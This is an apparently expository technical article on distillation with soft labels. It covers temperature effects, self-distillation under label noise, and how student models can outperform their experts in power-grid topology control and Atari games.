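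Sampling several answers per question approximates a soft label better than sampling one. For numerical outputs with independent noise, averaging k answers divides the variance of the target by k. In the language-model experiment, increasing the number of answers per question from one to five raised the students' average similarity to the reference answers from 0.319 to 0.353. The correlation between the students' variability and the expert's, measured as R², rose from 0.07 to 0.14, which is still low.

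### Which mistakes are expensive

Calibration hardly applies to the grid expert because its probabilities don't estimate how often anything happens. Its soft labels are useful because they contain information about costs that a chosen action doesn't.

The table compares three students that all give the best rewiring a probability of 0.5 but split the remaining 0.5 differently between the close second, at 89% load, and the bad action, at 98%. The last column is the average line load if the student samples its action.

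| Probabilities for the 88%, 89% and 98% actions | Chosen-action loss | Soft-label loss | Average load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.499, 0.001 | 0.693 | 0.69 | 88.5% |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.88 | 90.8% |
| 0.5, 0.001, 0.499 | 0.693 | 2.36 | 93.0% |

The chosen-action loss is the same for all three because it depends only on the probability of the best action. The soft-label loss puts them in the right order, but it doesn't rise in proportion to the average load. The load rises by about 2.2 points at each step down the table, while the loss rises by 0.19 and then by 1.48. The label gives the bad action almost no weight, so that action's probability barely affects the cross-entropy directly. The loss rises because probability is missing from the close second, and this penalty becomes severe only when the second action has almost no probability left.

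Softening a label doesn't by itself provide this information. Label smoothing, a common trick in classification, spreads a little of a chosen-action label's probability evenly over all the actions. Spreading 10% this way turns the grid label into 0.933, 0.033 and 0.033. The students in the top and bottom rows then both have a loss of 0.90, because smoothing makes no distinction between 89% and 98%. Menon and colleagues describe smoothing as accepting some bias in exchange for lower variance, which is why it can help a classifier.

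Information about how bad each action is matters most when the student can't fit its labels perfectly, perhaps because it is small or was trained on few similar states. Such a student will make some mistakes with either kind of label, but soft labels make those mistakes more likely to be near misses. Soft targets had the same advantage in the board game Hex. A student that fits its labels perfectly doesn't get this benefit. Its average load would be 88% if it matched the chosen-action label, and 88.3% if it matched the soft label and sampled from it.

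The loss can be made more sensitive to bad actions. In *Why distillation helps*, Menon and colleagues point out that standard cross-entropy gives every wrong label equal importance when comparing it with the correct one. They used the expert's scores to penalise implausible wrong labels more heavily than plausible ones, and tested this on matching Amazon products to categories. In a catalogue of about 13,000 labels, the student's top suggestion was right 79.1% of the time after training on hard labels, 81.3% with ordinary soft labels and 85.6% with the extra weighting, compared with 85.0% for the expert. In a catalogue of 670,000 labels, the weighting added only 0.2 points to the 34.6% from ordinary soft labels, leaving the student well behind the expert's 39.8%.

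### What the temperature decides

The temperature sets how large a difference in score must be to matter. Choosing 0.01 for the grid means treating a difference of one percentage point in line load as worth noticing and a difference of ten points as decisive. If the simulation's forecasts were typically wrong by two points, a one-point lead would mean little, and a higher temperature would be easier to justify.

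Temperature can also be applied when only probabilities are available, because it is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to 1, as Zheng and Yang (2024) show in *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching*. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a photograph of a cat the soft label 0.72 cat, 0.20 fox, 0.06 dog and 0.02 rabbit. A temperature of 2 changes these probabilities to about 0.50, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08, and a temperature of 0.5 to about 0.92, 0.07, 0.006 and 0.0007.

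People who train classifiers usually soften the labels because large networks tend to be overconfident. Up to a point, this can bring the probabilities closer to the true ones. Menon and colleagues used a 32-layer expert to train a 14-layer student on CIFAR-100 at temperatures from 1 to 5. The expert's probabilities were most accurate at a temperature of 2, and the student was most accurate at 3. Above 3, the student's accuracy fell rapidly.

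Action values often need sharpening instead, because even a clear mistake may change the total reward only slightly. Suppose a game usually ends with about 100 points and a careless move lowers the total by half a point. At a temperature of 1, the better move is only 1.6 times as probable as the careless one, and a student that sampled its moves from that label would play carelessly throughout a long game. At a temperature of 0.1, the better move is 148 times as probable.

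As the temperature approaches zero, the soft label turns into the chosen-action label, with probability split equally among any actions tied for first. An action that leads by only 0.0001 then gets all the probability, and the label no longer shows which other actions came close.

At the other extreme, the result depends on where the temperature applies. If it applies only to the label, the label approaches equal probabilities for all feasible actions, and the student learns to choose among them at random. In the original method of Hinton and colleagues it applies to the student's outputs as well. For K actions and a very high temperature, the softmax is approximately

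$$p(a)\approx\frac{1}{K}+\frac{s_a-\bar s}{KT}$$

where s̄ is the average score. Both sets of probabilities are nearly flat, but they match only if the gaps between the student's scores equal the gaps between the expert's. With the loss scaled up by T² to keep the gradients from vanishing, the student therefore learns the expert's scores themselves, up to a constant. Every gap then matters in proportion to its size, including the gap between two terrible actions that no sensible policy would take, and a small student may use up capacity on getting those right.

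Zheng and Yang recommend applying a moderate temperature to the label alone. They prove this is equivalent to adding a penalty on overconfident students to the usual loss. It also gave better accuracy in their image-classification experiments. They found that applying a temperature of 4 to both the label and the student's output made students more confident than ordinary training on hard labels did, even though the labels were softer.

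## How can a student beat an expert whose favourite action tops every soft label?

Hassouna and colleagues trained a power-grid student on soft labels made from an expert's simulated scores, and the student outperformed the expert. This is surprising because the softmax keeps the order of the scores at every temperature, so a student that matches every label exactly and always picks the most probable action takes the expert's action in every state.

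To beat its expert, a student must sometimes act differently. It may do so because it fits its labels imperfectly, follows a different rule for choosing actions, or learns from scores that hold more information than the expert used, such as action values that count later rewards.

The chess models of Zhang and colleagues beat their human sources by using a different rule for choosing moves. They sampled at low temperature, which removed scattered blunders. The grid expert has no such blunders to remove because it always takes its top-scoring action, but a rule that brings in new information can still help. Hassouna and colleagues' student simulates the actions on its ranked list in order and takes the first one that brings the busiest line below 90% of capacity.

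Fitting the labels imperfectly can help the student. A network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so when two states look alike but have different labels, the student can't match both. If it can't tell the states apart at all, its cross-entropy is lowest when its probabilities equal the average of their labels. The top action in that average can differ from the top action in every label that went into it, as can happen when two experts have different favourites but share a second choice.

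### An action that is second best everywhere

Suppose three grid states look identical to the student, perhaps because they differ only in a measurement it doesn't receive. Each state has its own best rewiring, which works badly in the other two. A fourth rewiring, B, is a close second in all three. The table gives the load on the busiest line after each action.

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Average |
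|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite in state 1 | 88% | 98% | 98% | 94.7% |
| Favourite in state 2 | 98% | 88% | 98% | 94.7% |
| Favourite in state 3 | 98% | 98% | 88% | 94.7% |
| B | 89% | 89% | 89% | 89% |

If the three states are equally common, chosen-action labels give each favourite an average probability of one third and B zero. A greedy student picks one of the favourites and gets an average load of 94.7%. In each state, soft labels at a temperature of 0.01 give that state's favourite 0.731, B 0.269 and the other two actions almost nothing. Averaged over the three states, B has a probability of 0.269 and each favourite has 0.244, so the greedy student now picks B, even though no single label ranks B first.

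This depends on the temperature. Let g be the gap in score between the local favourite and B, here 0.01. In each state B's probability is exp(−g/T) times the favourite's. Each favourite gets its high probability in only one state out of three, so B has the higher average when

$$e^{-g/T}>\tfrac13,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{g}{T}<\ln 3\approx 1.10$$

The condition leaves out the tiny probabilities of the bad actions, which is safe at low temperatures. In the example g/T is 1, so B's average is slightly higher than each favourite's. At a temperature of 0.005, g/T is 2 and B's average falls to 0.119, against 0.294 for each favourite. The soft-label student then does no better than the hard-label one.

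A low temperature can also give a dangerous action the highest average probability. Suppose one action gives a load of 88% in two of the states but overloads a line to 120% in the third, where a different action is best, and B still gives 89% everywhere. At a temperature of 0.01, the dangerous action has an average probability of 0.487 and B has 0.269, because the label gives almost no probability to either a load of 98% or a load of 120%. At a temperature of 0.1, B has the higher average, 0.420 to 0.300.

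Compromise actions explain how a soft-label student can beat a hard-label student, but not how it can beat the expert, which tells the three states apart and gets a load of 88% in each. To beat the expert's choice, B needs an advantage that the expert's scores leave out. For example, the forecast may be unreliable, so that with probability q the grid is in one of the other two states when the rewiring takes effect. The expert's choice then gives an average load of 88 + 10q per cent, while B still gives 89%, so B is better once q exceeds 0.1. Hassouna and colleagues offer a similar explanation, arguing that their student learned to favour actions that are viable in many states.

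### Averaging away noise in the scores

A student can also beat the expert on the expert's own measure if the scores are noisy. Suppose one rewiring is truly better than another by 0.01, and the simulation adds to each score an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The measured gap then has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √2, or about 0.014, so it has the wrong sign 24% of the time, and the expert picks the worse rewiring.

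Now suppose the student treats nine such states as one. The same rewiring is better in all nine, and the errors are independent from state to state. With chosen-action labels, the greedy student follows the majority, so it is wrong only if at least five of the nine labels are wrong, which happens about 4% of the time. A student that could average the scores would be wrong about 2% of the time, because averaging nine score gaps divides their standard deviation by three.

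Soft labels come close to this, but training averages the softmax probabilities and not the scores. For two actions, the label depends on the measured gap d through

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

which is nearly a straight line when d is small compared with T and flattens out near 0 or 1 when d is large. At a high temperature, averaging the probabilities is therefore almost the same as averaging the gaps. At a very low temperature every label is close to 0 or 1, and the average turns into a majority vote. A temperature of 0.01 is high enough in this example to bring the error rate down to about 2%.

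Most of the improvement over the expert comes from pooling the states, which works with hard or soft labels. Soft labels reduce the remaining errors by about half. The expert's errors also matter little here, since a wrong choice adds one percentage point of load and the errors therefore add only about 0.24 points on average. Noise matters more when it is large enough to reverse choices where a mistake adds much more load.

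### Learning from a model's own predictions

The best-developed theory of this effect is about self-distillation, where the expert and student have the same architecture. The expert learns from labels, some of them wrong, and the student then learns from the expert's predictions. The student has no extra capacity and often sees no new data, so any gain must come from the second round of training.

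Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, show that self-distillation averages labels over similar inputs. They study a classifier that trains only its last layer, on fixed features, with a penalty on large weights. The penalty is what prevents an exact fit. They assume that examples of the same class resemble each other more than examples of different classes, and they replace the softmax with a linear approximation. After t rounds of training, where the first round produces the expert, the output for an example is then

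$$y^{(t)}=\alpha^t\,e+(\beta^t-\alpha^t)\,\bar e+(1-\beta^t)\,u$$

Here e is the example's given label, ē is the average label of all examples of the same true class, and u gives every class equal probability. The constants satisfy 0 < α < β < 1 and depend on the weight penalty, the amount of data and the similarity between examples. Because α is smaller than β, the weight on e shrinks faster than the combined weight on e and ē.

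Suppose α is 0.4 and β is 0.8, there are ten classes, half the labels are right, and the wrong ones are spread evenly. An example that came with a wrong label gets these probabilities:

| Model | The wrong label it came with | The true class | Each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.442 | 0.220 | 0.042 |
| Student | 0.223 | 0.276 | 0.063 |

The expert's soft label ranks the wrong class first by a wide margin, yet the student ranks the true class first. Other examples of the same class outweigh this example's own label. In the limit of unlimited data, the model after t rounds corrects every such error if, within each class, the share of right labels exceeds the share of any one wrong label by more than

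$$\frac{1}{(\beta/\alpha)^t-1}$$

With these constants, the required margin is 1 for the expert, 1/3 for the student and 1/7 for the student's own student. No noisy data set can meet the expert's requirement. The margin in the example is 0.444. Each further round lowers the requirement but also flattens the output, which approaches equal probabilities for all classes as t grows.

Changing the labels can replace the extra rounds. Jeong and Chung assign a probability of one half to each of the expert's two most probable classes, so the expert's favourite no longer leads the runner-up. In their theory, the student is then always right as long as the correct label is the most common one among examples of each class, however small the margin.

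*Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise* (Das and Sanghavi, 2023) works out the noise levels at which the student beats the expert when there are two classes. When few labels are flipped, the expert corrects them itself. When nearly half are flipped, both repeat every flipped label. In between, the student is always right while the expert repeats the flipped labels. With one choice of weight penalty, the paper's theorem guarantees this when between 37.5% and 46.1% of the labels are flipped.

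*Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) analyses a case closer to imitation, in which the student never sees the original data and gets only fresh examples with the expert's chosen label for each. Under similar assumptions, the student corrects all the expert's errors if the error rate is low enough, but only matches the expert if the rate is just below 50%. Above 50%, wrong neighbours outnumber right ones and the student's accuracy falls to zero.

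### How large the gains are in practice

Real images don't fall into perfectly uniform classes, and the measured gains are much smaller than a jump to 100% accuracy. Das and Sanghavi trained classifiers on features from a pretrained image network, after replacing some training labels with random ones. The table gives each student's accuracy on test images minus its expert's, in percentage points.

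| Labels corrupted | Caltech-256 | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.37 |
| 10% | +2.51 | +0.63 | +0.10 |
| 30% | +6.14 | +1.34 | +0.47 |
| 50% | +8.54 | +2.11 | +1.12 |

The students gained nothing when the labels were clean and gained more with noisier labels, as the averaging theory predicts. At even higher noise, with 80% of the labels wrong, Jeong and Chung found that a student raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 42.7% to 44.8%. Two further rounds raised it to 45.3%, and using the two-class labels raised it to 47.5%. At 70% noise, however, the two-class labels did slightly worse than ordinary self-distillation.

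Part of the student's gain may come from comparing it with a badly tuned expert. Dang and colleagues trained experts and students on CIFAR-100 with a range of weight penalties, after corrupting 20% of the labels by swapping similar classes. At a penalty of 0.01, the student reached 57.3% and its expert 54.0%. But an expert with a penalty of 0.1 reached 57.7%, and its student, trained with the same penalty, reached only 47.3%. At a penalty of 1, the expert scored 35.9% and the student 2.3%, because averaging had removed the differences between classes along with the noise. For linear regression, Das and Sanghavi prove that the best self-distilled student can beat the best-tuned expert in some cases but not in others.

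*The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata, 2025) avoids this problem by tuning both models for the lowest error. It studies two overlapping clouds of points with some labels flipped. The analysis uses a method from statistical physics that isn't rigorous but agrees with the paper's simulations. Self-distillation lowered the error by less than 0.4 percentage points when the labels were clean, and by more when they were noisy. With noisy labels, students trained on the expert's chosen labels often did nearly as well as students trained on its soft labels, so the soft labels' extra information about other classes explains little of the gain in this setting.

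The gain also depends on the amount of data, and Takanami and colleagues found that it was largest with a moderate amount. An expert trained on very little data predicts too poorly to correct the labels, while one trained on a great deal has already averaged out most of the noise. They partly confirmed this pattern on photographs of cats and dogs with 40% of the labels flipped, where the error fell by about five percentage points at moderate data sizes.

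### Students fit the cleaner labels first

A student's fit is also imperfect partway through training, and the labels it hasn't yet matched tend to be the worse ones. Zhao (2023), in *Student as an Inherent Denoiser of Noisy Teacher*, observed this in parsing, which means working out a sentence's grammatical structure. The expert was Codex, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Given 50 human-labelled examples in its prompt, it labelled a much larger set of sentences. The student was T5-base, with 220 million parameters.

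Zhao compared the student's predictions during training with both the expert's labels and the correct parses. The student matched accurate labels sooner than inaccurate ones, and on some sentences its own parse was already better than the label it was being trained to match. This may be because correct parses follow patterns that recur across many sentences, so each one reinforces the others, while scattered errors have to be memorised one at a time.

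By the end of training, the student had an F1 score of 77.2 on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed English, against 74.5 for Codex. F1 combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the model found. On a collection of biomedical articles, the student scored 65.6 and Codex 62.3. These labels were hard, so the student beat Codex without using its probabilities.

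Zhao then used the order of learning to filter the labels. A student trained only on the labels that an earlier student had matched most closely scored 78.1 on the Penn Treebank. The score rose to 78.6 when a student trained on those labels relabelled the remaining sentences and a final student learned from both sets. In imitation learning, this filter may fail to remove an expert's systematic errors, because they also recur in a regular pattern and a student may learn them as early and as easily as correct habits.

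### Errors that similar states share

Averaging removes only the part of an error that varies between the pooled states. In the example with nine states, the averaged scores were wrong only about 2% of the time because all the errors were independent. If half the variance of the measured gap instead comes from an error common to all nine states, such as a wrong demand forecast, the expert still errs 24% of the time, but the average errs about 17% of the time. Averaging over unlimited states would reduce that only to about 16%.

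A constant bias is worse, because it can make the expert wrong most of the time, and averaging then makes the student wrong even more often, as a majority vote would. If the simulation always overrates the inferior rewiring by 0.02, the measured gap averages −0.01. The expert is then wrong 76% of the time, and a student that averages nine states is wrong 98% of the time.

Pooling also hurts when states that look alike need different actions. Suppose all the errors are independent again, but in some of the nine states the other rewiring is better, also by 0.01. The expert judges each state separately and errs 24% of the time in every row. The student applies one averaged decision to all nine states.

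| States where the other action is better | Student's error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 2% |
| 1 of 9 | 15% |
| 2 of 9 | 29% |
| 3 of 9 | 41% |

If one of the nine states is an exception, the student still makes fewer errors than the expert, though it usually gets that state wrong. With two exceptions, it makes more errors than the expert. Das and Sanghavi describe the same trade-off in linear regression, where relying more on the expert's predictions lowers the variance caused by noisy labels but increases the bias.

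We can't tell from the student's disagreements with its expert which of these situations it is in. Dang and colleagues describe two hypothetical worlds with identical unlabelled examples and expert answers, where the expert's predictions are correct on average in one world and the student's are in the other. Dang and colleagues show that a small set of correctly labelled examples is enough to work out how much weight to give each model. In a control task, the equivalent is to run both policies and compare their rewards.

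## What did the power-grid experiment show?

Hassouna and colleagues compared students trained on hard and soft labels in a simulated power grid. The hard-label students scored about as well as their expert, and the soft-label students scored higher. This is good evidence that the type of label mattered in this task, but weaker evidence about why, because the students and the expert also follow different rules for choosing an action.

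### The grid and the expert

Lines, generators and consumers meet at substations. Each substation contains several busbars, and equipment on the same busbar is connected (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). Moving one end of a line to another busbar can split the substation in two and send power along other paths. This costs almost nothing, while paying power stations to change their output is expensive.

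The test grid comes from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE launched in 2019. It has 118 substations and 186 lines. A program controls it in five-minute steps, and a full scenario lasts 2,016 steps, or one week. A line disconnects if its load stays above 100% for three steps in a row, which pushes its power onto other lines and can start a cascade. An adversary also disconnects random lines from a fixed list. Hassouna and colleagues gave every program they trained the same 2,030 switching actions, 2,000 from the winner of the 2022 competition and 30 from RTE.

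The expert does nothing until the load on some line exceeds 90%. It then uses forecasts of demand and generation to simulate every action one step (five minutes) ahead, and takes the action that gives the lowest load on the busiest line. It ignores the other lines and anything that happens later.

### From simulated loads to soft labels

The label algorithm adds very little to what the expert already does:

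1. In each state s, simulate every action a and record the peak load ρ(s, a), where 1 means 100% of capacity.
2. Give each action the score 1 − ρ(s, a).
3. Turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax at a temperature of 0.01.
4. Store the state with these probabilities as its soft label.
5. Carry out the expert's action and move on to the next state.

The algorithm needs no extra simulations, because the expert already computes all 2,030 loads and normally discards all but the lowest. It skips states in which no action can resolve the congestion. The soft-label students minimise the KL divergence from the soft labels, while the hard-label students use the same data but learn only the expert's choice.

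Hassouna and colleagues picked the temperature in preliminary tests and acknowledge that they did no full sensitivity analysis. With so many actions, the choice matters more than the earlier three-action examples suggest. In an invented example, the busiest line is at 95%, one action brings it to 88%, another brings it to 89%, and 1,500 others leave it at 95%. (The remaining actions are bad enough to ignore.) At a temperature of 0.01, the best action gets a probability of 0.37 and the second gets 0.13. The other half is spread over the 1,500 useless actions, at about 0.0003 each. At a temperature of 0.1, the best action would get only about 0.001, and the label would be nearly uniform.

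The experiment used each kind of label to train two kinds of network. One was a plain network that took the grid's measurements as a single list. The other was a graph network, which represented each piece of equipment as a node and passed information along the electrical connections.

### The scores

The evaluation used 52 scenarios, each run with 20 random seeds. The competition's score is 0 for a program that does nothing and 80 for one that completes every scenario. Scores above 80 also require low energy losses and operating costs. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation across seeds.

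| Agent | Mean score | Spread | Median survival, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 229 |
| Expert | 37.91 | 3.89 | 1,014 |
| Hard labels, plain network | 37.54 | 3.87 | 1,020 |
| Hard labels, graph network | 38.28 | 3.58 | 1,048 |
| Soft labels, plain network | 40.73 | 4.16 | 1,113 |
| Soft labels, graph network | 43.84 | 3.60 | 1,293 |
| Soft labels, graph network, line-failure check | 44.43 | 3.27 | 1,299 |

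The paper's headline gain of 17% over the expert comes from the last row, where the student also runs extra simulations of line failures before acting. Without that check, the gain is about 16%. The soft-label graph network typically survived 279 steps longer than the expert, or almost a day, but it still usually failed before the end of the week.

Hassouna and colleagues ran significance tests only on the variant with the failure check, comparing it with the expert and three other agents. Their published means and spreads are enough to test the other variants in the same way. With graph networks, agents trained on soft labels scored 5.56 points higher than those trained on hard labels, with a standard error of about 1.1. With plain networks, the difference was 3.19 points, with a standard error of about 1.3. Chance events in the test runs are therefore unlikely to explain the higher scores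 with soft labels, especially for the graph networks.

Some of the paper's other claims are less well supported. The failure check adds 0.59 points, which is well within the noise, and it lowers the median score from 43.96 to 43.49. The paper also describes a synergy between soft labels and graph networks. Soft labels raised the graph network's score by 2.4 points more than the plain network's, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.7.

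The spreads don't include variation from training, because the 20 seeds change only the test conditions. Two networks trained on the same labels from different starting weights can perform differently. The difference of 5.56 points may well hold across several training runs, but these seeds can't establish that.

### What the students do with their rankings

The expert takes the action with the lowest simulated load, while the student goes down its ranked list and takes the first action that brings the peak load below 90%. If no action on the list achieves this, the student does nothing.

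In the earlier example, where the three actions give loads of 88%, 89% and 98%, the expert takes the first action. A student that ranks the second action highest takes it, because 89% is good enough. A student that ranks the third action highest simulates it, rejects it and tries its next choice. The rule therefore prevents the student's worst mistakes, but the student can still pass over the action with the lowest load.

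The softmax keeps the order of the scores, so a student that reproduced every soft label exactly would act as the expert does, except in states where no action gets below 90%. In those states, the expert takes the least bad action and the student does nothing. The gain must therefore come from the student doing nothing in those states, from its imperfect fit to the labels, or from both.

The expert always picks the action with the lowest simulated load, so the student's advantage must come from something the one-step simulation leaves out, such as later demand, forecast errors or the adversary's next attack.

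Hassouna and colleagues argue that hard labels pass on the expert's tendency to choose actions that suit a single state but destabilise the grid afterwards. They think soft labels let the student learn which actions work across many states. This matches the mechanism of compromise actions. The training setup also allowed for this mechanism, because two features made the student less likely to fit the labels exactly. Dropout switched off about half the units in two of the graph network's layers at each training step, and training stopped once the validation loss had not improved for 20 epochs.

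They also argue, less convincingly, that the KL divergence suits the task because it penalises differences in probability and doesn't consider the order of the actions. But the divergence is zero only when the probabilities match, and then the order matches too. The loss tolerates a swap between two near-equal actions but doesn't favour it, so something else, such as averaging over similar states, has to make the swaps useful more often than harmful.

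The paper also gives no figures for how often the student's first choice differs from the expert's, or how far down its list the student usually goes. It is therefore unclear whether soft labels improved the first choice or the backups. They may well have improved the backups, since a hard label gives no direct information about which action should come second.

The hard-label results suggest that the run-time rule is not the whole explanation. Hassouna and colleagues' preprint describes the rule for their imitation-learning agent in general, so the hard-label students presumably used it too, yet they only matched the expert.

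### Hard-label students on a smaller grid

Two earlier studies complicate the case for soft labels. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024), in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, trained plain networks on hard labels for a grid with 14 substations. The labels came from two experts. One was greedy, much like Hassouna and colleagues' expert. The other also simulated the failure of single lines and chose the action with the lowest worst-case load.

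The researchers tested the student alone and in combination with each expert. In the combinations, the student acts until a line exceeds its limit, then the expert takes over. A simulation is also used to block any student action that would push a line over its limit. The table gives the percentage of days that each agent completed.

| Agent | No outages | Random outages |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 59.80 | 46.57 |
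| Greedy expert | 99.73 | 81.79 |
| Failure-checking expert | 100.00 | 92.39 |
| Student alone | 96.27 | 86.33 |
| Student with veto | 98.95 | 89.62 |
| Student with veto and greedy expert | 99.85 | 93.76 |
| Student with veto and failure-checking expert | 99.97 | 95.17 |

Under random outages, the student alone completed more days than the greedy expert, without simulating anything. But it had also learned from the failure-checking expert, which did better still. A test with one particular line out of service all day gives a cleaner comparison, because every label for that version of the grid came from the greedy expert. In that test, the greedy expert completed 94.77% of days and the student alone 88.18%. Together they completed 97.00%, so the student contributed something the expert lacked.

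De Jong and colleagues hadn't expected this result. They suggest that the network predicts rare actions even less often than the expert takes them. An action that is often the best choice probably works in many states, while a rare one may be overspecialised, so a bias towards common actions could leave the grid in sturdier layouts. This explanation is close to Hassouna and colleagues', but it doesn't depend on soft labels.

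The follow-up paper, *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, 2025), adds another possible cause. The students trained only on decisions from days that an expert completed. Leaving out the failed days removes some of the expert's errors before training begins, whatever the format of the labels.

The follow-up also gives some direct evidence that similar states can have different labels, as the averaging explanation requires. On a sample of 2,500 states, a graph network agreed with the expert 93% of the time when the most similar state had the same label, and 44% of the time when it had a different one. De Jong and colleagues think similar states may have different labels because the experts receive forecasts that the student doesn't. An expert can then choose different actions in two states that look identical to the student.

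Agreement with the expert was a poor guide to performance, because several actions often work in the same state. When tested with outages on lines that had always been in service during training, the plain network matched the expert's action in only 35% of recorded states but completed 84% of days. The better of two graph networks matched 65% and completed 88%, slightly more than the greedy expert's 86%.

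Hassouna and colleagues cite this follow-up as confirming that students can outperform experts. It does confirm this, but the students in question learned from hard labels. Nearly all the agents that beat the stronger expert could also call on an expert in emergencies. The exception was a graph network that had only the veto to help it and completed 95% of days, compared with the expert's 93%. Its training data covered the same line outages as the test.

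### Sampled labels from an unsteady expert

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, found a larger gain with sampled labels. Their expert was a neural network trained by trial and error, also on a 14-substation grid. They collected states in which at least one line was above 85% of capacity, sampled three actions for each state from the expert's probabilities, and trained a decision tree with 100 leaves on these state-action pairs.

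The tree survived 22% longer than the expert on average over 100 test episodes of up to three weeks. It completed 59 episodes, while the expert completed 37. A random forest, which combines 100 larger trees, did the same.

The tree most likely outperformed the expert for the same reason that low-temperature chess models outperformed their sources. The expert's training ended early, with its probabilities about as spread out as an even choice among four actions, and it sampled from them when it acted. The tree always takes its most probable action, which removes scattered errors. Dmitruka and Freivalds also suggest that the focus on stressed states and the tree's use of switch positions helped. A first step in separating these causes would be to have the expert always take its own most probable action. If it then matched the tree, the tree's advantage would have little to do with imitation.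 Dmitruka and Freivalds leave a comparison of hard and soft labels to future work.

### Planning ahead and predicted loads

Other recent controllers plan further ahead than the expert. *A Hybrid Curriculum Learning and Tree Search Approach* (2025) describes one that searches through sequences of actions on a 118-substation grid and keeps the grid running 5% longer than a brute-force baseline does.

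Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, adapted AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by combining a neural network with a search through possible futures. On a 14-substation grid, the search looked ahead for the action that would keep the grid running longest, and the network trained on that one action as a hard label. With a reward of 1 for each step the grid stayed up, the controller survived 98.4% of the four-week horizon on average, against 91.8% for the best reinforcement-learning baseline. The result suggests that scoring actions better can matter more than softening the labels, although Zetto and colleagues didn't test soft labels.

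Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, use nearly the same formula as the soft label for a different purpose. They train a network to predict the peak load after each action, divide minus that load by a temperature, and apply a softmax. Their formula omits the "1 −", which makes no difference because adding a constant to every score leaves a softmax unchanged. They use the resulting distribution to shortlist actions and to shift the probabilities of a second network, trained by reinforcement learning.

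On a 36-substation grid without an adversary, this controller earned 94.6% of the reward of a greedy expert that simulates every action, and took about 1/200 of the time. On the 118-substation grid it survived 435 steps on average, compared with 113 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 718 for a specialised competition agent. Each grid had only five test episodes, and the largest had no greedy expert. Dogoulis and Cordy's results therefore neither confirm nor contradict the soft-label experiment, which they cite.

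Among these grid studies, only Hassouna and colleagues trained the same networks on both hard and soft labels. None of the other studies repeated the comparison on another grid or with another expert.

### Controls that would separate the causes

The failure check makes the causes hard to separate. It takes the student's ten highest-ranked actions, simulates each with and without line failures, and picks the one with the lowest worst-case load. It simulates failures of the same lines that the adversary attacks, except for one whose loss always brings down the grid. The check therefore supplies information that the greedy expert never uses. Hassouna and colleagues didn't try it with hard labels or add it to the expert. In de Jong and colleagues' outage tests, an expert with a similar check completed about 11 percentage points more of the days than the greedy expert.

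A few further runs would show how much the label, the ranking and the run-time rule each contribute:

| Control | What it would test |
|---|---|
| The expert, doing nothing when no action gets below 90% | Whether the student's fallback helps by itself |
| A fixed list of actions, ordered by how often each got below 90% in training, with the student's run-time rule | Whether the ranking has to depend on the state |
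| Hard- and soft-label students that take their first choice without simulation | Whether soft labels improve the first choice or only the backups |
| Both students, taking the lowest simulated load among their top ten actions | Whether the gain depends on accepting any load below 90% |
| Soft labels with the probabilities below the top one shuffled among the other actions | Whether the simulated scores matter, or only the softness |
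| The failure check added to the hard-label student and to the expert | How much the check contributes without soft labels |
| Several training runs for each kind of label | Whether the gap exceeds the luck of training |

If the fixed list scored close to 43.84, the student would mainly have learned which actions are generally safe, and a simple count could replace the network. Neither the fixed list nor the modified expert requires training, because the simulations behind the soft labels already contain every load they need.

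## What happened in games, driving and other tasks where both kinds of label were tried?

Soft labels also did better than chosen-action labels in Atari games and the board game Hex. In driving, the result depended on the test routes. In chess and optimisation software, researchers changed so much besides the label that it is hard to tell what effect the label had. Most of this work dates from 2015 to 2021, and its players and drivers are weak by today's standards, but the question of which label works better is still the same.

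### Atari: one expert, three losses

Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, copied experts that had each learned one Atari game by trial and error. Each expert was a deep Q-network (DQN), which takes the last few screen frames and predicts a Q-value for every joystick action. A Q-value estimates the total reward that follows an action, with later rewards counting for less, so unlike the grid expert's scores, it covers more than the next step. The expert plays the action with the highest Q-value.

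The researchers trained each student on 500 hours of expert play, with the expert's Q-values recorded alongside the frames. They compared three ways of training students that had the same architecture as the expert. The first student learned only which action had the highest Q-value. The second learned to predict the Q-values themselves, with squared error as the loss. The third learned from soft labels, a softmax of the Q-values at a temperature of 0.01, by minimising the KL divergence. Each test began from a position in a human game, so a student couldn't succeed by replaying a memorised sequence. The table gives each student's score as a percentage of its expert's. The last row is calculated from the other four.

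| Game | Squared error on Q-values | Chosen action | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 33.9% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| Freeway | 99.4% | 101.4% | 103.5% |
| Pong | 94.4% | 94.9% | 100.9% |
| Q*bert | 122.2% | 147.6% | 155.0% |
| Geometric mean | 79% | 102% | 111% |

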